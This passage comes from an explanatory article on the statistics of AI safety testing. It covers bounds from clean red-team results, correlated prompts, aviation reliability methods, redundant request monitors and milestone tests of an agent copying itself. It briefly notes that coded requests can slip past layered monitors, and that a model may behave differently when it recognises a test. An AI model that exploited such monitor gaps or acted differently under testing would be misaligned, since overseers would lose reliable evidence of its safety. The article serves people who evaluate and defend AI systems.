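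A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The equation then becomes −np ≈ −3, so the bound is 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. Medical researchers use it for complications that have not yet occurred in any patient.

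The bound for a clean result is a special case of a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. For k failures in n trials, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. One failure in 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.91%. For the request monitor that missed 22 of 738 dangerous requests, the bound is about 4.2%, roughly half the 8% that Hoeffding's inequality gave. The difference is larger for a clean result. With 520 prompts, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives 5.4%, more than nine times the Clopper-Pearson bound.

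The bound from a test with no failures also shrinks faster as the test grows. Halving the 3/n bound takes twice as many prompts, as long as none of them produces a failure, while halving the margin from Hoeffding's inequality takes four times as many. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can do fundamentally better than Hoeffding's inequality for an arbitrary error rate.

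### How often an unsafe model passes

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight evaluation suites. It is a single-author preprint, but its figures hold up when recalculated. Its main quantity is the false-certification probability, the chance that a model with a given true failure rate still produces a clean result.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to get below 5% |
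|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the true failure rate is 1%, but none is when the rate is 0.1%. At that rate, StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, would pass a model 73.1% of the time. Reducing the chance of false certification below 1% would take 4,603 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100. At a true failure rate of one in 100,000, keeping false certification below 5% takes about 300,000 prompts. Every benchmark is far too small to verify the rates near one in a billion that aviation authorities ask for.

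Kaur ran no models for this audit. The calculation uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed failure rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, has 250 safe prompts for detecting excessive refusals, so a perfect score on it is no evidence about harmful replies. The 2,100 items belong to a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The figures for 250 and 2,100 prompts are therefore better read as figures for hypothetical red-team benchmarks of those sizes.

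A false-certification probability of 5% does not mean that 5% of the models that pass are unsafe, as the example of 1,000 monitors showed. Comparing two models is harder still. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model, and that AdvBench's 520 prompts give a 22.6% chance.

All these numbers apply only to prompts like those in the benchmark. Without an assumption linking benchmark prompts to deployment prompts, a result with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no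 large public collection of attack traffic to use instead.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur also asks how far a result should shift belief between two specific failure rates, one twice the other. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at one rate divided by its probability at the other. If the true failure rate is 1%, the probability of no failures in 520 prompts is 0.5%. If the true rate is 0.5%, that probability is 7.4%. This result therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the probabilities are 59% and 77%, so the factor is only 1.3.

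A single failure in 520 prompts favours a failure rate of 0.1% over 0.05% by a factor of 1.5, which makes it slightly stronger evidence than a clean result would have been. More generally, if the higher rate is p and the lower rate is p/2, a clean result on n prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about exp(np/2). With one failure, the failure itself favours the higher rate by a factor of 2, while the n − 1 clean prompts favour the lower rate by about exp(np/2), so the overall factor in favour of the higher rate is about 2/exp(np/2). The two results are equally strong evidence when np = ln 2, which for 520 prompts puts p at about 0.13%. Below that rate, one failure is the stronger evidence.

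Above that threshold, according to Kaur, the clean result is stronger evidence than one failure, and 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale when the higher rate is 1%. The arithmetic is right but easy to misread, because a single failure also favours the lower rate here. With 520 prompts, a company should expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, and it favours 0.5% by a factor of about 7. The two results favour different rates only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%.

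The factor the company needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 100. A clean result reaches that factor with 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1% and with 9,204 when it is 0.1%. The factor doesn't show whether the lower rate is acceptable, so strong evidence that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1% is of little use to a company that can't tolerate 0.5%.

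A clean red-team result is more informative when the attack succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Equally strong evidence from a benchmark would take about 4,400 clean prompts if the choice were between model failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the factor would be only 1.5, so a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a later clean result convincing. To learn how often the campaign succeeds against unsafe models, the company has to run it on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that almost no developer publishes the result of such a check. The check would also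 overstate the campaign's power against a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the previous replies, has run only one campaign. Counting the prompts as a hundred independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Why the usual error bar vanishes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave influential advice on how to report the uncertainty of language-model evaluations. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imagined population and uses the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. For pass-or-fail questions, with an observed rate p̂, the standard error and the 95% interval are

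SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and p̂ ± 1.96 × SE.

When no prompt fails, p̂ and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero whether the benchmark has 5 prompts or 5,000. The formula estimates variation in the population from variation in the sample, and a sample without failures has none. Bootstrapping has the same defect because it draws new samples from the observed results, and if all 520 are passes, every new sample will contain only passes.

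Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

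The 92.5% is an average over true failure rates from 0 to 1, and only about one in a hundred of those rates is below 1%. At the low rates that matter in safety testing, the normal interval can include the true rate far less often. With 520 prompts and a true failure rate of 0.1%, 59% of tests have no failures and give an interval that contains only zero. The nominal 95% interval therefore includes the true rate only about 41% of the time.

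Miller's advice and the objection to it apply to different evaluations. Miller says the number of questions must be large, and the normal interval works well for a 5,000-question mathematics test on which a model scores 65%. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for thousands of questions and decline to name an exact threshold. But for rare failures, the number of failures matters more than the number of questions. If the true failure rate is 0.01%, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of producing no failures, in which case the normal interval has zero width.

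Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a different approximation that behaves well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. They consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative because its intervals are wider than necessary on average. That is reasonable for comparing capabilities, but a safety claim needs the stated confidence whatever the true rate is. For a clean result on 520 prompts, the one-sided Wilson bound at 95% confidence is 0.52%. If the true rate were just above that, clean results would occur 6.7% of the time, so the bound would fail more often than the promised 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.57%, and it fails at most 5% of the time whatever the true rate is. The Bayesian bound is practically identical here, but its 95% is the probability that the rate is below the bound given the result, which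 depends on the starting assumption.

### Related prompts

Every calculation so far assumes independent trials. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson to certify black-box control software, and can make its trials independent by resetting the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode. A red-team benchmark has no equivalent reset, and its prompts are often rewordings of a few templates, so a model that resists one version is likely to resist the others.

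In the nine-template example from the first section, suppose the monitor catches all 738 requests. The upper bound on its miss rate is 0.41% if the requests count as independent observations, but 28% if they count as only nine observations.

Most cases fall between these extremes. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same family. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. Using 153 in the exact formula raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur notes that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends a model that draws each family's failure rate from a beta distribution, a flexible type of distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. With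 the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. The bound therefore depends on both the form and the strength of the dependence, and a result with no failures provides no information about either.

Miller handles related questions with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for correlation between outcomes in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. This correction doesn't help when nothing fails, because the added term multiplies together the outcomes' deviations from the average within each group, and those deviations are all zero.

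Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. When Qiu repeatedly drew one problem from each of 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals were almost the same width in both cases, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

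The correlation between variants in that experiment was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was typically below 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. No single correction factor would suit both benchmarks.

Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results. On GSM-Symbolic, widening the intervals with a correlation measured on 15 other questions restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of 10 earlier systems predicted the effect for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. A safety team could similarly measure how failures cluster in older models that did fail the benchmark. That would be better than assuming independence, but Qiu studied ordinary success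 rates, and rare harmful replies from a newer model may cluster differently.

### Repeated samples of one prompt

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful reply the next. Testers often sample several replies per prompt and therefore need to define what counts as a trial.

Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply more harmful than a fixed refusal, with five replies sampled per prompt. The exact 95% interval for the proportion of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per reply matters more to users, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers. Dividing 4 by the 1,640 replies could understate it, because some of the 4 prompts may have led to several harmful replies. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm measurement with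 exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for dependence.

Sampling more replies per prompt makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot replace adding new prompts. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Sampling five replies per prompt then cuts the variance of the average score by a little over half. This gives the company the precision of about 2.1 times as many prompts, but it takes five times as many replies. However many replies the company samples, the variance here cannot fall by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which prompts happen to be in the test.

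In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) studied what safety tests can miss when they take only a few samples per prompt. The study used about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. A shallow test took three replies per prompt at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. A deeper test took 100 replies per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Failures included harmful replies, failures to refuse and incoherent text.

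In the shallow test, 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failures. The average failure rate was 14.4%, with three models between about 7% and 11% and the fourth near 32%. In the deeper test, some prompts that had looked safe failed intermittently, and models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. In a preliminary experiment on Gemma, with 100 replies per prompt, the failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

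Three clean replies are very weak evidence about a single prompt. The exact upper bound on the prompt's failure rate is 63%, compared with 3% after 100 clean replies. A prompt that fails 2% of the time will show no failures in three samples 94% of the time, but in 100 samples only 13% of the time. Sampling each prompt many times is therefore a good way to find unstable prompts, and it matters when an attacker can try again.

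Broadwater goes further and concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates the failure rate. But sampling fewer replies per prompt does not by itself bias the estimate. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, the expected share of failures is 2% whether a tester samples three replies or 100. More samples raise the expected number of prompts that fail at least once, but not the expected average failure rate. The shallow estimate is noisier and can be too low or too high. A company that wants to bound the average rate across many prompts should usually spend its budget on new prompts rather than on more replies to old ones.

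### Failure types that have not yet appeared

A team that finds some failures may still want to know about the kinds it has not found. Suppose testers run 520 independent red-team sessions and record which of 20 listed failure types occur in each. Twelve types appear at least once and eight never do. For any one type named in advance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.58% on its probability per session, but the team wants a bound for the most probable of the types that happened not to appear.

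Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study this quantity. A type with probability p stays unseen through n sessions with probability at most exp(−np). Their simplest bound adds this up over all M possible types, as the earlier bound did for a million candidate monitors, and sets the total equal to δ, which gives

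p = ln(M/δ)/n.

For 20 types and 520 sessions at 95% confidence, the bound is 1.15%. It grows slowly with the length of the list, reaching 1.9% for 1,000 types. The team can't tighten the bound by replacing 20 with 8 in this formula, because the data determined which eight types were left. Colombi and colleagues give tighter bounds that validly use the observed counts, and prove that no valid method can do much better than ln(K/δ)/n in general, where K is the number of unseen types.

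When no session shows any failure, the correction is unnecessary because the exact bound of 0.57% applies to failures of all types together, and no single type can be more common than all types combined.

Red-teamers rarely have a complete list of possible failures. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of failure types is unlimited, no bound calculated in advance from n and δ alone can be valid. For example, running 520 sessions does not by itself guarantee that every unseen type has a probability below 2%. If there were a billion types, each with a probability of 3%, about 130 of them would probably remain unseen. But the average session would then show 30 million types, which the testers would notice. A bound that uses the observed number of types per session can therefore work even without a complete list. If the 520 sessions showed 52 occurrences of failure types in all, the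 formula from Colombi and colleagues gives a bound of about 1.1% for the most probable unseen type.

This result assumes that types occur independently and that each keeps the same probability from session to session. It bounds the probability of each unseen type separately, so many rare types could still have a substantial combined probability. These probabilities are for sessions like those the testers ran. Once someone discovers and shares a jailbreak that would turn up in only 1% of test sessions, attackers can use it in every session of their own.

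## Flight software and failure rates too low to test

At 95% confidence, a clean result on 520 prompts cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 200. Aviation has a much stricter target. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil transport aircraft as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The paper cites a calculation that shows why such a low rate is reasonable. If a system just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

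The target failure rate is hard to verify for software because software failures come from design faults, which are present from the start but cause failures only when particular inputs occur together. Engineers can overload a wing in a test and infer that it will hold under normal loads, but software has no comparable measure of stress. Neither does a learned monitor, which may catch one wording of a request and miss a slightly different one.

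### Three billion hours without a failure

If the failure rate is constant, the rule of three applies with hours in place of prompts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one failure per billion hours, the test must run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait on average 1.1 million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

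Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the required testing enough. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.7 while the total testing time grew by a factor of 11.7. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove less and less risk. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Repairs can also introduce new faults, a particular problem for learned monitors because retraining on a few missed requests can change the scores of many others.

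Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that testers can check for failure rates this low, a system that rarely receives input. If a system receives one input a month in real use, and testers can run an input every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

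A request monitor is easier to run quickly than flight software, but labelling limits the test more than computing does. At 1,000 requests per second, the monitor could score three billion dangerous requests in 35 days. Someone also has to confirm that each request is dangerous, and one person checking a request a minute, day and night, would need about 5,700 years.

The company may not need a rate of one in a billion. If it receives 1,000 serious requests for weapons help a year, a miss rate of one in 1,000 lets through about one a year. One miss per 1,000 years would require a miss rate of one in a million, and showing that would take about three million test cases without a miss.

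### What a long clean run predicts

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which gives a probability for the system's future directly. It needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test. They first tried a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the posterior density of the hourly failure rate λ is t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging exp(−λt), the chance of surviving a further t hours, over this posterior gives

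P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of a million. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion clean hours first.

The result depends on the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is rather unrealistic. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that gives this result already puts that chance at 45.8%, and the test raises it only to 50%. The other priors they tried needed at least as much initial belief, so nearly all the confidence came from what the assessor believed before the test.

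Certification authorities responded by asking for other evidence. The aviation figure officially excludes software faults. The avionics standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit for them, because the available methods could not give enough confidence, and asks instead for good development practice and documentation. *Design for Validation* quotes an official of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had certified the Airbus A320, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Littlewood and Strigini object that a target derived from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft must cover failures from every cause.

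They find a more defensible policy in guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry. Under these guidelines, safety-critical software is never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs a lower rate must add separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000.

### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

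Engineers can reduce the number of trials if they can prove that the software is correct on most inputs. Suppose a proof covers all but a share w of the inputs that arise in use. Failures can then occur only in the remainder. If n runs drawn at random from the remainder produce no failures, the failure rate there is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, and

total failure rate ≤ w × 3/n.

If w is 1% and 3,000 runs on the remainder are all clean, the failure rate there is at most one in 1,000 and the total failure rate is at most one in 100,000. Sampling from all inputs would take about 300,000 clean runs for the same bound.

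*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) turned this idea into a tool called DiSE, which divides a program's inputs into regions according to the branches the program takes. An automated solver tries to prove that the program behaves the same way throughout a region, and DiSE samples the regions where the proof fails. One example is a small safety monitor whose inputs are usually low numbers. The solver proves that the monitor is correct for every input below 50, which covers 99.4% of use. A run drawn from the remaining 0.6% is about 175 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.

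Ray and Thakkar calculate that sampling alone needs three billion clean runs for a target of one failure in a billion runs. A proof that covers all but a thousandth of the inputs reduces this to three million, and a proof that covers all but a millionth reduces it to 3,000. They calculated these figures from the formula and did not test such a strict target in their experiments. On 126 programs from a public collection, DiSE found the exact rate for 59, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proof as far as possible. The median margin was 0.3 percentage points for DiSE, 4.3 for that method and 0.05 for sampling alone, which gave the tighter interval on 62 of the 126 programs. Combining proof with sampling is most useful when failures are rare and confined to a small region.

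The formula also requires the true distribution of inputs. Ray and Thakkar assumed a distribution for the 126 programs and left the case where developers have to estimate it to future work.

The proof depends most on a formal specification of the correct answer, which a learned monitor lacks. A solver can check whether a program ever divides by zero, but no formula defines which requests would help someone build a weapon. The company could prove that the software around the monitor always blocks a reply when the monitor's score exceeds the threshold. That would rule out one kind of failure, but the monitor could still give a dangerous request a low score. DiSE also does not support floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks use throughout.

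Even if the company could prove the monitor correct on 99% of dangerous requests, attackers would have reason to use the other 1%. If they all did, w would rise to 100%, and 3,000 clean runs would support a bound of only one in 1,000.

### Starting from a partial belief

Conservative Bayesian inference is another way to handle the choice of prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains that assessors often choose a standard family of priors for convenience, which does little harm when the data include enough failures to outweigh the prior. The choice matters much more when no catastrophic failures have been recorded, and assessors can usually justify only a few facts about their prior. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the method considers every prior consistent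 with those facts, updates each one on the test results, and reports the posterior least favourable to the claim being assessed.

For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that the request monitor's miss rate is at most one in 10,000, with no view on how the rest of her belief is distributed. The monitor then catches 1,000 dangerous requests out of 1,000, and she wants to claim that it misses at most one in 1,000. The worst prior makes a clean result as unlikely as possible if the claim is true and as likely as possible if it is false. It therefore puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. A clean result has a probability of 90.5% at the first rate and 36.8% at the second, so her belief in the claim is now at least

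(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 95.7%.

No other prior consistent with her initial belief gives a lower figure. Without a prior, she would need 2,995 clean trials to reach 95% confidence in the same claim. But most of the 95.7% comes from the 90% she started with. If she had started 50% sure, the same test would have given 71%.

The method also shows which claims testing cannot strengthen. Suppose she wants to claim a miss rate of at most one in 10,000, which she was already 90% sure of before testing. The worst prior for this claim puts the other 10% of her belief just above one in 10,000, where a clean result is practically as likely as at one in 10,000, so her guaranteed belief stays at 90% however many clean trials follow. If she mistakenly used the worst prior for the earlier claim, she would report 95.7%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020)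 warns about this kind of error because the worst prior depends on the claim, and using the wrong one always makes the result too optimistic.

Two further papers, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), extend the method to test results that may depend on one another. Even a small doubt about independence can matter. Suppose 1 of the assessor's 10 percentage points of doubt covers the case where the miss rate is just above one in 1,000 and all the trials succeed or fail together. Her belief that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 is 95.0% after 1,000 clean trials and 97.1% after 10,000, but only 38% after 50,000. A monitor that misses one in 10,000 would very probably have failed by then, so the long clean run suggests that the trials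 were not independent. She might suspect that the test requests were all variants of a few that the monitor handles well.

One possible basis for the initial 90% is the development process's track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a process has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the assessor started with no idea how often it succeeds, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%.

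Here a success means an earlier monitor with a miss rate of at most one in 10,000. To show that by testing, the company would need about 30,000 cases without a miss for each monitor, or 240,000 for all eight. The prior reduces the testing needed on the new monitor by about 2,000 trials, so it is worthwhile only if the earlier monitors' records already exist. The new monitor must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. A monitor trained on new data to stop new kinds of attack could differ from the earlier ones in the ways that matter most.

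Records of real use are another possible source for the prior belief. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe running a learned component in shadow mode, where engineers record its outputs but the system does not act on them. They criticise methods that assume a single failure rate for all conditions. They estimate a rate for each type of situation and how often each type occurs. If a monitor misses one in 10,000 ordinary dangerous requests and one in ten coded ones, and 1% of dangerous requests are coded, the overall rate is about 0.11%. If coded requests rise to 10%, the overall rate becomes about 1%, although the monitor has not changed. A prior based on the earlier overall rate would then be badly wrong. Whatever its source, the prior belief is an assumption that a developer would have to defend in its safety case.

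### Backup monitors with shared faults

Redundancy works well against hardware failures, so engineers have tried it with software. Several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about three in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, yet testers would only need to measure each version's failure rate of one in a million.

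The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the probability of a system failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. In the best-known experiment on the question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed simultaneously far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. There was some debate about the experiment's credibility, but others confirmed the finding.

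Versions can fail together even if their developers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of dangerous requests are cleverly disguised, and each of two monitors misses half of those, independently of the other, and catches everything else. Each monitor then misses 1% of dangerous requests. Both miss a quarter of the disguised requests, which is one dangerous request in 200. That is 50 times the rate of one in 10,000 that would result if their misses were independent across all dangerous requests.

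Learned monitors have more ways to share faults than programs written by separate teams. Two monitors may start from the same pre-trained model, learn from the same labelled examples, and copy the same labelling mistakes. Knight and Leveson studied programs that people wrote, so their results do not show how much the failures of learned monitors overlap. A company can measure this overlap by running both monitors on the same dangerous requests and counting those that both miss.

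Showing that two monitors rarely miss together takes as much testing as showing that a single monitor rarely misses. Showing that joint misses occur at most once in 10,000 trials requires about 30,000 trials without one. Butler and Finelli warn against inferring independence from a shorter test. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and simultaneous failures occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no simultaneous failures. An engineer who then assumes independence will calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

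A second monitor can still help by catching requests that the first misses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diverse software versions can be expected to be more reliable than a single one. But multiplying the two monitors' miss rates is not a valid way to calculate how many requests both will miss.

### Testing the steps of a failure separately

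Some harmful outcomes require several successes in a row. An AI agent trying to set up a copy of itself might have to rent a server, install software and transfer files. Evaluators can run the agent several times from a prepared state at the beginning of each step, or milestone. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what evaluators can conclude if the agent fails every time.

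In their model, the agent must pass k milestones in order and has a budget of B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. The result depends on what a failed attempt costs. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all k milestones in an unbroken run. Such a run can end at B − k + 1 different points, so

P(agent completes the task) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…p_k,

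where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of passing each milestone in one attempt. If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, its successes can fall anywhere among its attempts, and the probability grows much faster with the budget.

They apply this to a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. For a fixed sum of the four pass probabilities, the chance of passing all four milestones is highest when each has the same probability p. The highest p compatible with 40 failures at 97.5% confidence satisfies (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p is about 8.8%. The probability of passing all four in a row is then p⁴, about 0.006%. By comparison, 40 failed runs of the whole task would only show that a run succeeds at most 8.8% of the time.

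If failures send the agent back to the start, the inequality shows that the agent's chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. The claim that the 40 failures support therefore depends on whether the agent can save its progress, which the evaluators have to establish separately.

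These results hold for an agent that learns and changes its approach, provided it cannot skip milestones or find another route and every attempt uses up part of the budget. The most important condition is that, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds the chance evaluators would measure from the prepared state. Learning something useful in an early step could break this condition, and so could a hidden common cause. If one trick opens two milestones and the agent knows it in 10% of campaigns, it passes both in 10% of them, but multiplying the separate rates gives an estimate of 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the evaluation does not test whether the prepared states are representative in this way.

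The same reasoning applies to a chatbot with layers of protection. An attacker might have to get a request past an input monitor, persuade the chatbot to answer, and get the answer past an output monitor. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates would give a very low figure, but a request in code might defeat all three layers at once. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a worst-case result by Bishop and Povyakalo. If a system fails only when every component fails, and the failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately gives no better bound than testing the whole system.

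The company can avoid assuming independence by testing the output monitor only on attacks that have passed the earlier layers. Suppose those layers stop all but 1% of attacks, and the company wants to show that the output monitor misses at most 1% of the rest. The monitor would have to catch all of 299 such attacks, and collecting them would take about 29,900 attempts. This is about the number needed to test the whole system for a failure rate of one in 10,000. To save work, the company would need a more efficient way to produce attacks that pass the earlier layers, and would then have to correct for having chosen them, as importance sampling does.

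## Estimating rare failures of language models

Estimating a low failure rate takes even more runs than putting an upper bound on it. The standard error of a low failure rate p estimated from n runs is about √(p/n). If a model fails once in 100,000 requests, reducing the standard error to one in a million takes about ten million runs. Importance sampling takes fewer runs because it tests mostly where failures are likely and then corrects for that choice. Other methods extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test, or search a model's possible replies for harmful ones. Some of these methods give a proven bound, while others give estimates or forecasts that can be far too low without any sign of it in the data.

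### Reweighting a biased sample

Let P(z) be the probability that case z arises in real use, and let f(z) be 1 if the system fails on z and 0 if it does not. Testers choose a different distribution, Q, under which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(z) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

failure rate = Σ P(z) f(z) = Σ Q(z) × [P(z)/Q(z)] × f(z).

The last expression is the average of f(z)P(z)/Q(z) over cases drawn from Q. The testers therefore draw n cases from Q, give each failure a weight of P(z)/Q(z), and divide the total weight by n. On average the result equals the true failure rate, provided Q can produce every case in real use on which the system might fail.

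In an earlier example, a monitor missed one in ten coded requests and one in 10,000 ordinary ones. Coded requests made up 1% of dangerous requests, so the overall miss rate was about 0.11%. Suppose the company draws 1,000 test requests, each with an even chance of being coded. A missed coded request then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and a missed ordinary request 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The test should produce about 50 coded misses, with a total weight of 1. Divided by 1,000 requests, that adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. Ordinary misses add the other 0.01 points on average. The variance is about a fifth of that from 1,000 requests drawn at their natural frequencies, so the company needs about a fifth as many requests for the same precision.

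The ideal Q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single draw would be enough to determine it. Testers approximate this distribution because constructing it exactly would require already knowing where the failures are.

### When the interval fails

Testers usually report the weighted estimate with a normal interval, which again reflects only the failures that the test found. Suppose the monitor misses one in 1,000 ordinary requests, which makes the true overall rate about 0.2%. In 61% of tests, the 500 or so ordinary requests will include no misses. The estimate will then be about 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.13%. This interval excludes the true rate, and it is narrower than it would be if the test had found a miss among the ordinary requests. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains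 the true rate only about 39% of the time.

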